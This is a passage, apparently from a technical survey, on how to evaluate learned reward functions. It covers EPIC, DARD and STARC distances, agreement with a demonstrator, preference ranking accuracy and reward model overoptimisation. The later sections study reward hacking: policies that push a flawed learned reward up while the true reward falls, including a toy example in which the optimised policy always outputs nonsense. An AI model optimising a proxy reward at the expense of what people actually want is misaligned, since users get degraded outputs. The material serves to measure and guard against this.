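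### Which rewards count as the same

A neural network's reward has no short list of meaningful weights to compare, so a metric has to compare the reward values themselves. Simply subtracting one reward from the other penalises harmless differences, such as rescaling, and can miss the most serious ones. For example, a reward multiplied by a millionth is almost identical numerically to the same reward multiplied by minus a millionth, but the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

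To define a better distance, we first have to decide which rewards are equivalent. Gleave and colleagues count two rewards as equivalent if multiplying one by a positive number and adding potential shaping gives the other. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is potential shaping with a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state, so it also gives an equivalent reward. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities and starting states.

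The distance between equivalent rewards should be zero even when the functions differ. A distance that allows this is called a pseudometric. Like an ordinary distance, it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues' distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

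$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula takes the reward for a transition, subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, adds $\gamma$ times the average reward for leaving $s'$, and subtracts $\gamma$ times the overall average reward. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, which lowers their average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels this change. The term for $s'$ similarly cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ that shaping adds, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

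This example uses three rewards in a world with two equally likely states, X and Y, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The first reward gives 4 for each step that ends in Y. The second adds shaping to the first, using a potential of 0 for X and 8 for Y. The third gives 4 for each step that switches states.

| Move | Pays for Y | Same, shaped | Canonical form of both | Pays for switching | Its canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
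| X to X | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| X to Y | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Y to X | 0 | −8 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Y to Y | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

With the shaped reward, the average reward is 4 for moves out of X, −4 for moves out of Y, and 0 overall. The canonical value of the move from X to Y is therefore 8 − 4 + 0.5 × (−4) − 0 = 2, the same as for the unshaped reward.

The second step removes the scale. It takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over some set of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

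$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. In the example, the first two rewards are at distance 0. Without the canonical form, their correlation would be 0.71 and their distance 0.38. The reward for switching has no correlation with the reward for Y, so their distance is 0.71. The two gridworld rewards that lead to the same path until the agent can slip have an EPIC distance of 0.27, so the difference can be detected without adding slipping to the gridworld.

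### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits regret:

$$J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If they make some transition ten times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 10. The bound holds in untested environments, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur there.

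The bound is numerically very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as high as 400. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor multiplying $\lVert R\rVert_2$ and the distance can then reach 128,000. The theorem therefore establishes that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but experiments are needed to determine whether a distance of 0.05 is good.

In PointMaze, where a point has to get around a wall, Gleave and colleagues measured each reward's distance from the true one with transitions from a random policy, from an expert and from a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

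| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
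| "Mirage" | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separate the two rewards that could be used to train new policies from the two adversarial ones that couldn't, and they also do so when the wall is moved. But the four learned rewards fall into two groups that are far apart, so the table is weak evidence that EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately designed the reward in the last row, Mirage, to be misleading. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and an expert almost never does, so with either kind of coverage Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, yet a policy trained on it fails. Only the mixture, which gets around the wall and then wanders, visits the spot often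 enough to reveal the problem. Regret would also have revealed it, because an optimiser searches for high rewards that a fixed set of transitions may not include.

A simpler distance uses the correlation between the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. Gleave and colleagues show that this distance is unreliable when episodes can start in different states, because shaping then adds a different amount to each episode's return depending on its start. Suitable potentials can push the distance between any two rewards to 0 or to 1.

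### DARD: leave out what can't happen

The averages in EPIC run over all pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contains no such transitions, so the learned reward's output for them is arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in the averages.

Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, keeps the Pearson distance and changes the averages:

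$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

A model of the environment now supplies the next states. $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The shaping still cancels. Most transitions in the formula are physically possible, but the last term pairs nearby states that a single action may not connect.

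To isolate the problem, Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward that equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. In Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on the true reward. Its DARD distance was 0 and its EPIC distance 0.53. Learned rewards showed the same fault. These are the results for two of them, with transitions from a random policy:

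| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Fitted to true reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted to true reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two rewards in the wrong order and DARD ranks them correctly. But DARD distances don't indicate how much return is lost. In Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to dodge moving balls, the second reward is four times as far from the true reward as the first and lowers the return by a tenth. In Reacher, it is only about 30% further away but lowers the return by 60%.

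Unlike EPIC, DARD depends on the environment. If the robot moves somewhere with different physics, transitions that were impossible under the model may start to happen, and most of them did not count toward the distance. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have almost the same reward, as happens with short time steps and a smooth reward function. What remains after subtracting the local average is then mostly noise.

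### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, compare

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that EPIC and DARD fail to ignore some changes in reward that they should. Both distances penalise shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action, even when the average reward stays the same and the environment is known. Together with shaping and rescaling, these shifts are the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies in that environment.

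STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with three steps. The first reduces each reward to a form that is free of both shaping and shifts between outcomes. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, such as the random one, and calculate

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that $\pi$ expects from state $s$ under the reward in question. The result is how much better action $a$ is than what $\pi$ does on average in that state. The second step divides this by its own size, which removes the scale. A reward that comes out as zero everywhere stays as it is. The third measures the distance between the two results.

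The two buildings make a convenient example, because each route is a single step. With a random policy, the first step just subtracts the average value of the routes in the same building. Take the average reward under each posterior as the learned reward, and use ordinary Euclidean length for the other two steps:

| Reward | A | B | C | D | E | Distance from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (true) | 4 | 2 | −6 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
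| Spread posterior | 3.7 | −0.3 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 1.7 | 1.18 |
| Concentrated posterior | −1.4 | −0.9 | 2.3 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1.96 |

The largest possible distance is 2, so the concentrated posterior's reward is nearly the opposite of the true one. In building one alone, the spread posterior has zero regret, but its distance would be 0.41 because it undervalues B. Choosing between A and C by coin toss is worth 6.5 on average under the learned reward, more than B's 6, but under the true reward it is worth 5 and B is worth 8. A perfect optimiser would take A and never face this choice, but a weaker one might.

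### Why both bounds matter

The STARC guarantees cover that weaker optimiser. Suppose training replaces policy $\pi_1$ with a policy $\pi_2$ that the learned reward rates at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true return can fall by at most

$$U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R,\hat R)$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant $L$: there is always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least that large. The upper bound means that a small distance can't hide a disaster. The lower bound means that a large distance isn't a false alarm, because some step that looks like an improvement under the learned reward really would do harm.

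EPIC has neither property in this form. Its bound grows with the size of the true reward instead of the gap between the best and worst policies. If a reward consists mostly of amounts that no policy can influence, its size is large and the gap is tiny. A loss that is small relative to the reward's size can then be as large as the whole gap. EPIC also gives no lower bound, because some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies identically in every environment. For example, suppose one reward gives 1 if a certain action leads to state X and 0.1 if it leads to state Y, and the other swaps the two amounts. Both give higher returns to policies that take this action more often, whatever the probabilities of reaching X and Y are.

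Nobody has proved an upper bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues give a three-state counterexample to a lower bound. In their example, the agent moves in a circle whatever it does, and every possible transition has zero reward. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions can still have a positive DARD distance because of the last term in the formula.

A policy's return is the sum, over all transitions, of the transition's reward times how often the policy makes it, with later occurrences counting for less. So any reward function is a vector of weights, and the frequencies are the features. STARC distances amount to measuring the angle between two such vectors after removing every direction in which no choice of policy can change the frequencies, while the weight cosine measures the angle with those directions included.

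There are many STARC distances, and Skalse and colleagues prove that any two of them differ by at most a constant factor. Two STARC distances can still rank two learned rewards differently by how close they are to the true one.

### How STARC compares in experiments

Skalse and colleagues measured how well 223 distances correlated with regret on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. With Euclidean length throughout, the correlations were 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. With sums of absolute values instead, STARC reached 0.873. Other choices of norm had a larger effect on EPIC, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one unsuitable combination.

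The experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, whereas the theorems concern the worst case over all pairs of policies. The comparison also suits STARC, because the environment was known and fixed, and few transitions were possible in it. EPIC is meant for environments that may change. The results support using STARC to judge a reward in a known environment, but they don't show which distance better predicts behaviour in a new one.

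A second experiment is less encouraging. Skalse and colleagues estimated the distances from samples in Reacher, which is too large for exact calculation. A shaped version of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, came out at 0.90. A reward with a second, less valuable target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the negated true reward at 1.71. The order is right, but the bounds depend on the size of the distance, so an estimate of 0.90 for two equivalent rewards makes the bounds useless here. Skalse and colleagues think the estimate is too high because it sums absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

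### What the distances require

Every distance needs a set of transitions, and gaps in that set distort the result. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. When rewards are available only for observed transitions, EPIC's averages have too few terms. In a test with eight states, they applied random shaping to the same reward 1,000 times and each time calculated one canonical value, which should have stayed the same. Its standard deviation was 0 with all transitions available, 2.84 with a third of them missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own distance adds terms so that the shaping cancels better over the transitions in the data.

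They also object to the amount of computation STARC needs. Comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid reinforcement learning, but calculating $V^\pi$ for a large environment means training a neural network for each reward. Skalse and colleagues reply in effect that the policy is fixed and can be random, so there is no need to search for good behaviour. This removes the main source of trouble with regret, the weak optimiser, but training the networks still takes a lot of computation.

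The hardest requirement to meet is having the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for data sets that come with true rewards, because they make it unnecessary to train a policy. Such data sets come from simulators and benchmarks. If the true reward exists but takes a lot of work to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in for it once. By the triangle inequality, a learned reward's distance from the true one is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's error. Using this bound requires knowing that error, which nobody knows for a real person's preferences.

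## Policy agreement with the demonstrator

Policy agreement is how often the learned policy picks the same action as the demonstrator in the states where the demonstrator acted. Researchers can measure it using only recorded behaviour, whereas regret and reward distances require the true reward, which nobody has for a real person.

### Counting matches

Arora and Doshi call this measure learned behaviour accuracy. It is the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs that the learned policy reproduces, so it counts each state as often as the demonstrator visited it. In simulations, researchers know the demonstrator's policy in every state, so they can count each state once instead. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) report this unweighted percentage in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

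Agreement can differ a lot depending on whether states are weighted equally or by how often they appear in the demonstrations. In the example with two buildings, a demonstrator who follows R1 takes routes A and D. With the spread posterior, the robot takes A and E, so it agrees with the demonstrator in half of the states. If 95% of the demonstrations come from building one, where both take A, the weighted agreement is 95%.

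Held-out likelihood also takes the policy's confidence into account. Researchers set aside some demonstrations, fit the reward to the rest, and average the log of the probability that the learned policy gives to each action in the set they kept back:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If each state has two actions, a policy that gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 51% everywhere and one that gives it 99% both have perfect agreement, but their average log-likelihoods are −0.67 and −0.01. If the demonstrator chooses between two equally good actions with equal probability, the best expected average log-likelihood is −0.69, and agreement will be about 50% however good the learned reward is.

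### Similar agreement, very different returns

Ratia and colleagues compared several methods on a sailing task, in which a boat has to reach a goal quickly while the wind changes at random. Ordinary moves cost between 1 and 4, changing tack costs 3, and sailing into the wind costs 100,000. The demonstrator's return was −11.76. These are some of the results, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Share of states that match | Return |
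|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, full gradient | 93.87% | −11.76 |
| Policy matching, one-step gradient | 93.91% | −416 |
| Policy matching, full gradient | 90.90% | −1,630 |
| Multiplicative weights, approximate gradient | 85.43% | −395 |
| Multiplicative weights, one-step gradient | 86.29% | −16,814 |

The maximum likelihood policy differed from the demonstrator's in 6% of states but performed no worse. Ratia and colleagues point out that some states have several optimal actions, and a mismatch also matters little in a state that the boat rarely reaches. The policy in the second row matched the demonstrator's slightly more often but performed far worse.

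Most of the losses came from a few moves into the wind. Each such move loses 100,000, so the second policy's loss corresponds to about one such move in 250 voyages (ignoring discounting), which is too rare to change agreement much.

### When one mistake leads to others

Weighting by the demonstrator's visits solves only part of the problem, because a learner that makes a mistake may reach states the demonstrator never visited. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound for tasks in which each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's states, its total cost over $T$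 steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. With disagreement in 1% of states and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the maximum cost of an episode.

A learner that would agree with the demonstrator at 99 of an episode's 100 steps can still lose all the reward. If it always gets the first step wrong and that mistake is irreversible, it never reaches the states where it agrees. If it instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, never recovers from its first mistake, and each step is worth one point, the sum in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an expected loss of about 37 points. A third learner that follows the demonstrator perfectly in 99 episodes out of 100 and disagrees at every step of the remaining one would lose at most 1 point per episode on average.

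A more useful figure here is the share of demonstrations that the learner reproduces without any disagreement. It is 0% for the learner that fails at the first step, 37% for the one that makes random mistakes and 99% for the one that fails in a single episode. For deterministic policies, the expected loss is at most the share of demonstrations with any disagreement times the maximum possible loss in an episode.

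*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also analyses whole trajectories, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about imitation. For learners that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, its bound on the loss grows only in proportion to the episode's length when the number of demonstrations is fixed. This requires a deterministic demonstrator, a policy that uses the same rule at every step, and a set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator sometimes chooses at random, as people do, the loss can again grow quadratically with the episode's length.

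The older inequality still holds alongside Foster and colleagues' result, and it is tight even in problems with three states. Their guarantee depends on how the learner was trained and how many demonstrations it had, so someone who knows only that a policy agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time can't use it.

### Weighting disagreements by their cost

One remedy is to measure agreement in the states that the learner visits. Ross and colleagues let the learned policy act, ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each state, add the answers to the data and train again. Suppose the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states it visits over $T$ steps, and one wrong action loses at most $u$ in total reward if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. The learner then loses at most $uT\epsilon$ in reward relative to the demonstrator. With $u = 2$,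 the bound for 1% errors over 100 steps falls from 100 to 2. But the demonstrator has to be available to answer, so recorded data is not enough.

A learner can agree closely with the demonstrator in the states it visits and still behave terribly. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of driving near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert always advises going straight on, which is easy to imitate. A learner could therefore get high agreement by driving off the cliff immediately.

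The solution is to weight each disagreement by the return it loses. Let the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator for the rest. Increasing $t$ by one changes who chooses a single action, so the change in expected return is the cost of that choice. Adding up these changes from no learner steps to all $T$ gives

$$J_R(\pi_E) - J_R(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \hat\pi}\big[V_t^{\pi_E}(s_t) - Q_t^{\pi_E}(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\big]$$

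Here $V_t^{\pi_E}(s_t)$ is the return the demonstrator would collect from step $t$ onwards, and $Q_t^{\pi_E}(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))$ is the return if the learner chooses the action at step $t$ and the demonstrator then takes over. If the demonstrator is optimal, the left side is the learner's regret. An action that differs from the demonstrator's but is equally good adds nothing to the sum, while a disastrous action, such as driving off a cliff, adds a lot to it.

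Computing this weighted agreement requires the true reward, or at least an estimate of how bad each mistake is. Ross and Bagnell get their estimates by interrupting the learner at a random step, trying an action, then handing control to the expert and measuring the cost that follows. They argue that even a crude estimate can help, since it is enough to know that falling off a cliff is very bad.

### One policy, opposite rewards

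Even a policy that matches the demonstrator's in every state leaves open what the demonstrator wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain behaviour by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, biases included. Suppose planner $p$ and reward $R$ produce the observed policy. Define the opposite planner $-p$ as one that treats any reward the way $p$ would treat its negative. Then

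$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A driver who takes route A in building one may have reward R1 and choose well, or have the negative of R1 and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations predict the same actions in every environment, so they have the same agreement and the same likelihood, and we can't tell them apart by watching the driver elsewhere.

A robot that only copies the driver is unaffected if the inferred reward has the wrong sign, but a robot that optimises that reward will seek the outcomes the driver likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without assumptions about the planner, every reward is compatible with the behaviour. Whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some of these rewards.

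The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Negating both makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity can't tell $R$ from $-R$. Some useless explanations are also very short:

- The planner ignores the reward and always follows the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
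- The planner takes the largest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

Each explanation is only slightly longer than a description of the policy itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because it has to generate the policy.

They also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable must be longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest. A very long explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if people actually work by planning towards goals. The problem of the opposite sign remains whether or not the conjecture holds.

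To infer a reward, a method needs an assumption about how people choose, and observation alone can't provide it. The standard human models already include one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the return leaves every probability unchanged. Assuming that $\beta$ is positive rules out the negated reward. This means assuming that people choose what they prefer more often than not, which is reasonable for most everyday choices.

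Agreement also counts copying a person's consistent mistakes as success. Suppose the demonstrator always takes route B in building one out of habit, although A is worth 2 more to them. A robot that copies them there has perfect agreement and a regret of 2, while a robot that takes A has no regret and no agreement. (Inverse learning error would also penalise the better robot.)

### Changing the environment or the agent

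Arora and Doshi argue that rewards should transfer better than policies. A small change in the environment, such as noisier movements, can make a copied policy useless, whereas an agent with the right reward can plan again. This suggests testing predictions based on a learned reward after the environment changes. In building one, A is the best route under both R1 and R3, so seeing the demonstrator take A doesn't distinguish them. If A is closed, the demonstrator should take B under R1 and C under R3, so the next choice can rule one of them out.

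Researchers can also change the agents. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) infers a hidden rule that sets several agents' payoffs based on their joint actions, as congestion tolls do. The agents are simulated learners that keep a score for each action, update the scores from the payoffs, and usually choose higher-scoring actions. The method uses only the actions and searches for the payoff rule that makes them most likely.

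An and Du evaluate recovery with two metrics besides likelihood. Payoff-difference error compares the true and inferred differences between an agent's possible payoffs. Counterfactual validity measures whether the inferred rule still predicts behaviour when the agents change. To test this, they change the agents' learning rate, $\beta$ and rate of random exploration, and simulate the agents under both the true and the inferred rule. They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of joint actions, which is zero if the distributions are identical.

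Inferred rewards can fit the observed choices and still mispredict the choices of other agents. Suppose one action's reward is 1 higher than another's and the agents have $\beta = 2$, so they choose the better action 88% of the time. A researcher who wrongly assumes $\beta = 1$ will infer a reward difference of 2 and also predict 88%. For new agents with $\beta = 0.5$, the true rate is 62%, but the inferred rewards predict 73%.

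In An and Du's experiments, versions of the method that assumed the wrong learning parameters had large counterfactual errors in every setting where they were tested. With the right parameters, the method recovered payoff differences well even in games with 40 to 300 agents, but its counterfactual error grew with the number of agents. A small error in the payoffs therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions of what a large group will do.

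These tests used simulated agents, whose learning parameters An and Du could change. With people, the closest equivalent might be to vary how much time or information they have to make a choice. To interpret the result, researchers would have to assume that more time brings people's choices closer to what they want, which is another assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Choosing questions that can certify a policy

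When states are chosen at random, most comparisons between the robot's actions and the demonstrator's are redundant, because many states test the same thing. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short "driver's test" that any robot can take. In the exact version of the test, passing must guarantee that the robot's policy is optimal under the human's reward from every state.

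They assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward, and that this reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same known features. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted feature totals after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the human's optimal policy. A robot with reward weights $w'$ passes if

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

for every state, every action $a$ that is optimal for the human and every action $b$ that isn't. The strict inequality excludes the all-zero reward. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so the tester can drop them and turn the rest into questions.

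In one gridworld, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, and two questions are enough to check its policy. To pass, the robot has to prefer going to the goal over wandering across more land, and crossing land over crossing water. Because the robot is assumed to act optimally for one reward throughout, its answers also cover states that aren't in the questions.

Without access to the robot's reward or preferences, the tester can only ask what the robot would do in particular states. Brown and colleagues point out that such tests can't give an exact guarantee, since a policy that chooses partly at random may choose the correct action during the test and a different one later.

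They also tried an approximate version in a driving simulator, for human testers who can compare trajectories but can't write down their reward. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot reward in the evaluation correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real human answers, accuracy was 72%, which is far too low for certification.

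Brown and colleagues prove that two questions are enough to verify a robot, to within a chosen loss, across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward. But for each question, the tester must build a custom environment and inspect the robot's entire optimal policy in it. The proof also still assumes that the robot is rational, which is easier to justify for a robot with an explicit reward and a reliable planner than for a neural network trained to copy actions. A robot that states preferences based on one reward but acts on another could pass a preference test and still drive badly.

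## Accuracy at predicting human preferences

Policy agreement compares a learned policy with what a person did. Ranking accuracy compares a learned reward with what people said they prefer. It uses comparisons in which somebody has marked one of two items as better, and it is the share of them in which the learned reward scores the marked item higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat R(x_i, y_i^+) > \hat R(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

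For a language model, $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i^+$ the preferred response and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

### Why it became the standard score

Ranking accuracy requires only labels, unlike regret and reward distances. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for the metric's popularity. Computing ranking accuracy is also fast, because it doesn't require training a policy.

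RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly sets one correct response against three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. One part of the new benchmark covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green".

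A perfect score may be impossible when the labels come from people. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, people choose a response whose reward is higher by 1 only 73% of the time, so even their true reward would predict only 73% of their choices on such pairs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. One of the strongest reward models tested agreed with 66.6% of the votes. Without knowing how consistent the voters are, we can't say how much of the remaining third comes from the reward model's errors.

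Accuracy also gives every wrong pair the same weight. In building one, the true values of routes A, B and C are 10, 8 and 0. These are four learned rewards that get the order partly wrong:

| Learned order, best first | Pairs ranked correctly | Route taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 2 of 3 | A | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 of 3 | B | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 of 3 | B | 2 |
| C, A, B | 1 of 3 | C | 10 |

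Two reward functions with the same accuracy can lead to very different regret, and halving the accuracy can leave regret unchanged. A robot that optimises perfectly takes the route its reward function ranks highest, so its regret depends only on that route, while accuracy depends on the ranking of all the routes.

### Low test error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies error-regret mismatch, where a learned reward has a low average error on test data but produces a policy with high regret. The paper proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error can still lead to high regret.

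A single-step task is enough to see why both results hold. Let $d(y)$ be the share of the test data that consists of output $y$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average absolute error of the learned reward. The error on $y$ can't exceed $\epsilon/d(y)$, or it would push the average above $\epsilon$ on its own. If the rarest output has share $d_{\min}$, then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{d_{\min}}$$

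The factor of 2 allows for a reward that underrates the best output and overrates the one the policy chooses. With three routes that appear equally often, the bound is six times the average error, which is small enough to be useful. A language model can produce so many different responses that most have a share close to zero, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

Suppose a language model has three possible responses to a prompt, and the learned reward is wrong about only the rarest:

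| Response | Probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.002, and the learned reward correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of different responses sampled from the model. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward always produces nonsense, and its regret is 1, the highest possible.

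The damage depends on how hard something searches for high rewards. A simple way to search is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the user gets the one with the highest learned reward. For the example above, the average rewards are:

| Responses sampled | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.63 |
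| True reward | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

At first the search mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones. Beyond about eight samples, it mainly finds more nonsense.

Developers usually try to prevent this by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(\hat R/\lambda)$ and rescales. In the example, the average true reward is 0.91 with $\lambda = 0.3$, 0.79 with $\lambda = 0.2$ (slightly worse than no training), and 0.03 with $\lambda = 0.1$. A suitable penalty helps, but a developer who sees only the learned reward can't tell which value of $\lambda$ is suitable. Fluri and colleagues prove that penalties of this kind don't remove the mismatch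 in general.

### Overoptimisation

When further optimisation raises the learned reward and lowers the true one, researchers speak of overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it develops. They used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators, trained other reward models on its answers, and optimised policies against those. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the formula

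$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the human models.) The reward rises, peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and then falls. The two coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the learned reward model, so the researchers could predict the curve for other sizes.

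Larger policies started out better and gained less from optimisation, but they overoptimised about as much as smaller ones, and their true reward peaked at about the same distance from the initial policy. A KL penalty raised the learned reward a policy could reach at a given distance but didn't measurably improve the true reward, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping early.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and the same formula fits it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the true reward and found that the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

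The early work left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement $\Delta$ over the starting policy:

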